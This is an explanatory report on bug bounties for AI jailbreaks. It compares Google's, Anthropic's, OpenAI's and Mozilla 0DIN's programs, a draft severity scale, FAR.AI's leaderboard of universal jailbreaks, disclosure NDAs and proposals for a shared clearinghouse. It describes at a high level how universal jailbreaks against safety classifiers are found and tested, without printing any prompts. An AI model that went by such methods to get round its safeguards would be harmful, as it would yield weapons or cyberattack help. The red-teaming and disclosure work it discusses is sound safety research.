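- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, reviewers stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise they add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower.

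Anthropic illustrates the first point with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have scored high for capability gain. A jailbreak that does so today scores zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

Google applies a cruder version of this principle when it excludes harmful uses that other tools already allow. A jailbreak that passes this first check is then graded on Anthropic's scale, but it is still ineligible under Google's rules because of the own-session exclusion.

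Because reviewers add the scale's scores together, a well-known, easy technique that helps attackers slightly could outrank a secret one that helps them a great deal. Anthropic allows for this by letting reviewers raise the level when a single output is dangerous enough by itself. A technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but a bounty that set its payments this way would pay researchers less if they kept their findings confidential.

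Anthropic says it is drafting the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and Quartz (2026) repeated this. Neither explains what Google has contributed. The draft covers only cyberattacks, so it provides no scores for help with chemical or biological weapons. It also doesn't commit any company to paying for reports.

The software industry has long rated ordinary vulnerabilities on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and jailbreaks may soon have a similar one. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed a CVSS-style rating system, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). It grades a jailbreak by the capabilities it adds, its scope and how easily someone can deploy it. A company that helps to write such a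 scale presumably thinks that some jailbreaks are much worse than others and that reviewers can tell which, but Google's bounty does not distinguish between them.

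## Would paying for jailbreaks make AI models safer?

Paying for jailbreaks would probably make models safer if a company paid only for universal jailbreaks that could lead to severe harm, and then fixed what researchers found. Researchers have found such jailbreaks through bounties. But nobody has shown that bounties are the reason some models resist jailbreaks better than Gemini does, and the highest-paying programs don't let researchers talk about what they find.

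### Who pays for jailbreaks

In August 2024, no tech company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). That month Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as weapons and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* explains that invited researchers would attack safeguards the company hadn't yet released. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

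In May 2025 Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $25,000 and limited the scope to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). That round ended on 18 May, and a longer-running program replaced it four days later. By June 2026 the maximum was $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

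OpenAI has a public bounty for safety problems, but it excludes jailbreaks. When OpenAI (2026) launched the bounty on 25 March, it said it wouldn't reward reports of a model using rude language, for example, or giving information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI may still pay, case by case, for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear fix.

OpenAI pays for jailbreaks through separate private programs. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of its biology and chemistry questions. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty an ongoing program and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000.

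Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs a program called 0DIN that buys reports of flaws in other companies' models. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists four Gemini models, so a researcher whom Google won't pay for a Gemini jailbreak may be able to sell it to Mozilla. The scope page lists a price of only $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak, although 0DIN's general terms allow up to $5,000 when the severity is high.

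The table shows the main terms in 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are the source for the limits on what researchers in Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs can disclose.

| Program | What it accepts | Top reward | Who can take part | Whom the finder can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's private bounty | Universal jailbreaks that unlock harmful biological information | $35,000 | Invited researchers and approved applicants | Nobody without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
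| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak channel | Jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks | None | Anyone | Other affected companies, and the public once Anthropic agrees on the timing |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a preset biology challenge | $50,000 | Approved applicants | Nobody outside the program without OpenAI's consent |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Jailbreaks of widely used models, including Gemini | Usually $1,000 | Most adults, but not employees of Mozilla or the model's maker | Nobody until 0DIN publishes the flaw, if 0DIN buys it |

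Like Google's program, Anthropic's public security bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic asks people to report these by email instead. The main difference from Google is that Anthropic and OpenAI each also run a private bounty for a few severe harms.

None of these programs pays for ordinary hallucinations. Even the Effective Altruism Forum post, which calls for much broader bounties, would exclude hallucinations until they become so rare that a company's own tests no longer find new ones.

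### What bounties have found

Anthropic has published the most about its jailbreak bounty results. In its first bounty, 183 active participants attacked a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous prompts and answers. Each participant had a list of ten forbidden questions, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten in detail, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*.

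Anthropic also ran a public challenge with eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another a borderline-universal one, and the other two needed several separate jailbreaks. HackerOne's business is running bounties, so it has a reason to present the challenge as a success, but the results are concrete and Anthropic was willing to pay for them.

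A broader contest went much worse. In 2022 OpenAI invited the public to submit problematic answers from ChatGPT. It received 1,500 entries and gave 20 winners $500 each in credits for using its models. *AI Safety Bounties*, a 2023 Rethink Priorities report by Patrick Levermore, cites one researcher's view that the submissions taught OpenAI nothing valuable and mostly added examples of problems it already knew about. The researcher blamed the contest's design, and would have asked each entrant for a set of examples that pointed to one specific flaw.

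Levermore's report comes closest to an independent defense of Google's reasoning. He expected bounties to work less well for AI safety than for cybersecurity because AI flaws are harder to fix quickly. He also thought a single submission was unlikely to make a model much safer, though many submissions together could show which problems were common. Google makes both points, but Levermore still thought bounties were worth trying. No named researcher outside Google appears to have published a defense of its decision to exclude even the most severe jailbreaks.

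### Why some models resist jailbreaks better

The strongest apparent evidence for bounties comes from FAR.AI's comparison of four leading models in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested each model with 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 combinations chosen by an experienced tester. They tested five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area.

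| Model | Company | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 |

The two companies with private jailbreak bounties, Anthropic and OpenAI, had no failures, while the two without them had hundreds. With only four companies to compare, anything else that Anthropic and OpenAI have in common could explain the difference just as well as the bounties.

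Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defenses, in which one filter can catch what another misses. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defenses with ChatGPT Agent that July. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute explained in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team had helped both companies by finding attacks on their systems, reporting them and working with the companies on fixes. Anthropic also had its own staff and outside researchers test Fable 5 before releasing it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

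A company may also start a bounty because its safeguards are already good, since a company that has spent a year building filters has something worth testing. The comparison is also harder to interpret because FAR.AI tests models for OpenAI before release, which may have given OpenAI an early chance to defend against the kinds of attack FAR.AI tends to use.

The test has other limits. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were relevant and specific enough to act on, but not whether they were accurate or would help an attacker. They also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, so a zero in the table doesn't mean a model is secure. 0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* claims that 11 jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalog already worked on Fable 5 in June 2026. That doesn't necessarily conflict with FAR.AI's result, because 0DIN doesn't require the jailbreaks it buys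 to be universal, and Anthropic added a new filter before FAR.AI ran its tests.

FAR.AI's results also raise doubts about how much Google would learn from a bounty. The expert's combinations succeeded far more often than the random ones (for Gemini, 46% were universal, compared with about 2%), but they mostly exposed the same weak points. When Timm and colleagues ranked the ten pairings of the two weak models with the five areas by how often attacks succeeded, the expert and random rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match).

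Google could therefore find many of Gemini's weak points by running cheap automated tests itself. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness in the test belongs to a known class of attack for which defenses already exist. If that is right, Google's most urgent task is to install those defenses. A bounty would become more useful afterward, when easy jailbreaks no longer work and finding new ones takes skill.

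Outside ratings don't separate Google from the companies that pay for jailbreaks, either. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers' safety practices, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment in its Summer 2026 index, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave report. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. The grade covers much more than bounties, so it can't show that bounties are useless. In a July 2025 comparison of seven companies, the institute noted that Google's program excluded jailbreaks, and it listed only Anthropic as having a bounty for universal jailbreaks.

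### Silence and self-grading

Researchers who join Anthropic's or OpenAI's private bounty must sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid them to discuss "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the program without the company's consent. OpenAI's agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and all communications.

Some secrecy is sensible, because a working jailbreak for biological weapons could do great harm if someone posted it online. But a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) with no end date also hides how many jailbreaks researchers found and how long the company took to fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that such an agreement may even stop a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same flaw. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA for "the privilege of telling an organization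 what's wrong with them".

People already probe chatbots for fun and post what they find, and Levermore warned in 2023 that a bounty could pay them to stop publishing. By not paying for jailbreaks, Google at least avoids paying people to keep quiet about Gemini's flaws. 0DIN is more open, since it plans to publish every flaw it buys, but it sets no deadline for publishing flaws in models and waits until it decides that they no longer matter for mainstream models.

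The companies also judge how severe the flaws in their own models are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have a reason to understate severity, because a company that accepts a universal jailbreak can no longer claim that its model withstood outside testing. In FAR.AI's experience, developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, and they alone decide when to fix the flaws. A preset list of questions makes it harder to dispute whether a jailbreak worked, but the company still decides whether each answer was detailed enough.

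### How much do bounties pay out?

The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that OpenAI's safety bounty pays too little. It counts only six rewarded reports since July 2025 and puts the average payout over the latest three months at $250, the program's minimum.

OpenAI's announcement has no award figures to confirm this, and it dates the public launch to March 2026. The program may have run privately before then, or the post may have the wrong start date. The six awards came from the bounty that excludes jailbreaks, so they don't show what OpenAI pays for jailbreaks. According to the post, the most likely explanation for the low number is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust. Anthropic's public challenge paid far more, an average of $13,750 per winning team.

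A bounty for a weak model could have the opposite problem. If Google had paid OpenAI's rate of $50,000 for each of the 231 expert jailbreaks that FAR.AI found in Gemini, it would have paid about $11.6 million, more than two-thirds of what it spent on all its bounties in 2025. But many of those jailbreaks probably exploit the same few weaknesses, so a sensible program wouldn't pay for each one separately. Anthropic's security bounty pays only once for several vulnerabilities with the same cause. A jailbreak bounty could use the same rule, though someone would have to work out which jailbreaks share a cause.

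### The flood of invalid reports

Google has good reason to worry about that work. In March 2026 it warned that its open-source bounty was receiving a huge number of AI-generated reports (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Some described attacks that couldn't happen, and others identified real coding mistakes that no attacker could reach. Google demanded stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for certain minor flaws, but it still had to suspend most of the program in October.

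A public bounty for every jailbreak would probably attract even more reports, since anyone can type a prompt. But universal jailbreaks are relatively easy to check, and a company could do so with little work by using FAR.AI's method. FAR.AI's staff first tried each combination on eight harmful requests per area and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, and tested only those that passed again on the full set of 72. Most bad submissions would fail at the first step, which software can run without a person reading the report.

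Judging the remaining answers is harder. Experts who reviewed FAR.AI's test requests disagreed more about chemistry and explosives than about other areas, because some requests could also have an innocent purpose. Google would need specialists who could settle such cases and handle dangerous material securely.

Anthropic and OpenAI limit the workload by choosing who can take part. Anthropic said in 2025 that it kept its program invite-only so it could respond to submissions promptly. This excludes most of the spam, but also skilled amateurs with no track record.

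### Three other ways to handle jailbreaks

Google could run **a bounty for severe universal jailbreaks only**. It could publish the kinds of harm it covers, keep the exact test questions secret and pay once for each underlying technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose that companies publish their grading rules and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. Under their proposal, an NDA could cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could still describe their work in general terms after a fix and warn governments and other affected companies. These changes would remove much of the secrecy without giving attackers usable instructions.

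Another option is **an unpaid channel that acknowledges reports**. Anthropic's cyber jailbreak channel requires no NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened it under pressure after the US government's order against Fable 5, and they want the same terms for biological and other jailbreaks. When they tried Gemini's feedback tools, the worst problem they found was that people who report a jailbreak get no reply. A similar channel at Google would fix that. It would also cost less than a bounty and attract fewer people looking for easy money.

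An unpaid channel might also attract fewer skilled researchers, because finding a universal jailbreak in a well-defended model can take a lot of work. Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market. Nobody has published figures comparing what paid and unpaid channels receive, so it's unclear how much the money matters.

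The most ambitious proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would collect jailbreaks for every company. It would grade reports on one scale, tell all the affected developers at once and give them a limited time to respond before the researcher could publish. Participating companies would fund the rewards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave model the idea on CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988.

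A clearinghouse suits jailbreaks because the same technique often works on several models, and an attacker who fails on one model can try another. It would also stop companies from being the only judges of their own flaws. The main danger is that its large collection of working jailbreaks would be an obvious target for thieves.

Researchers have already built part of a system for reporting AI flaws and rewarding the people who find them. In March 2025, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* presented a proposal by 34 authors for bounties, legal protection and a shared system for reporting AI flaws. A reporting tool called FLARE-AI followed in July 2026. A person fills in as few as six fields, and the tool prepares a single report for every developer, security body and database that may need it (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws,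 So We Built One*, 2026).

FLARE-AI can pass reports to CERT/CC, whose experts review them and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. But it offers no rewards, and at launch it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. Zhu and colleagues consulted Google while designing it but didn't name the organizations that had agreed to receive reports, so someone using it to report a Gemini jailbreak might still have had to contact Google separately.
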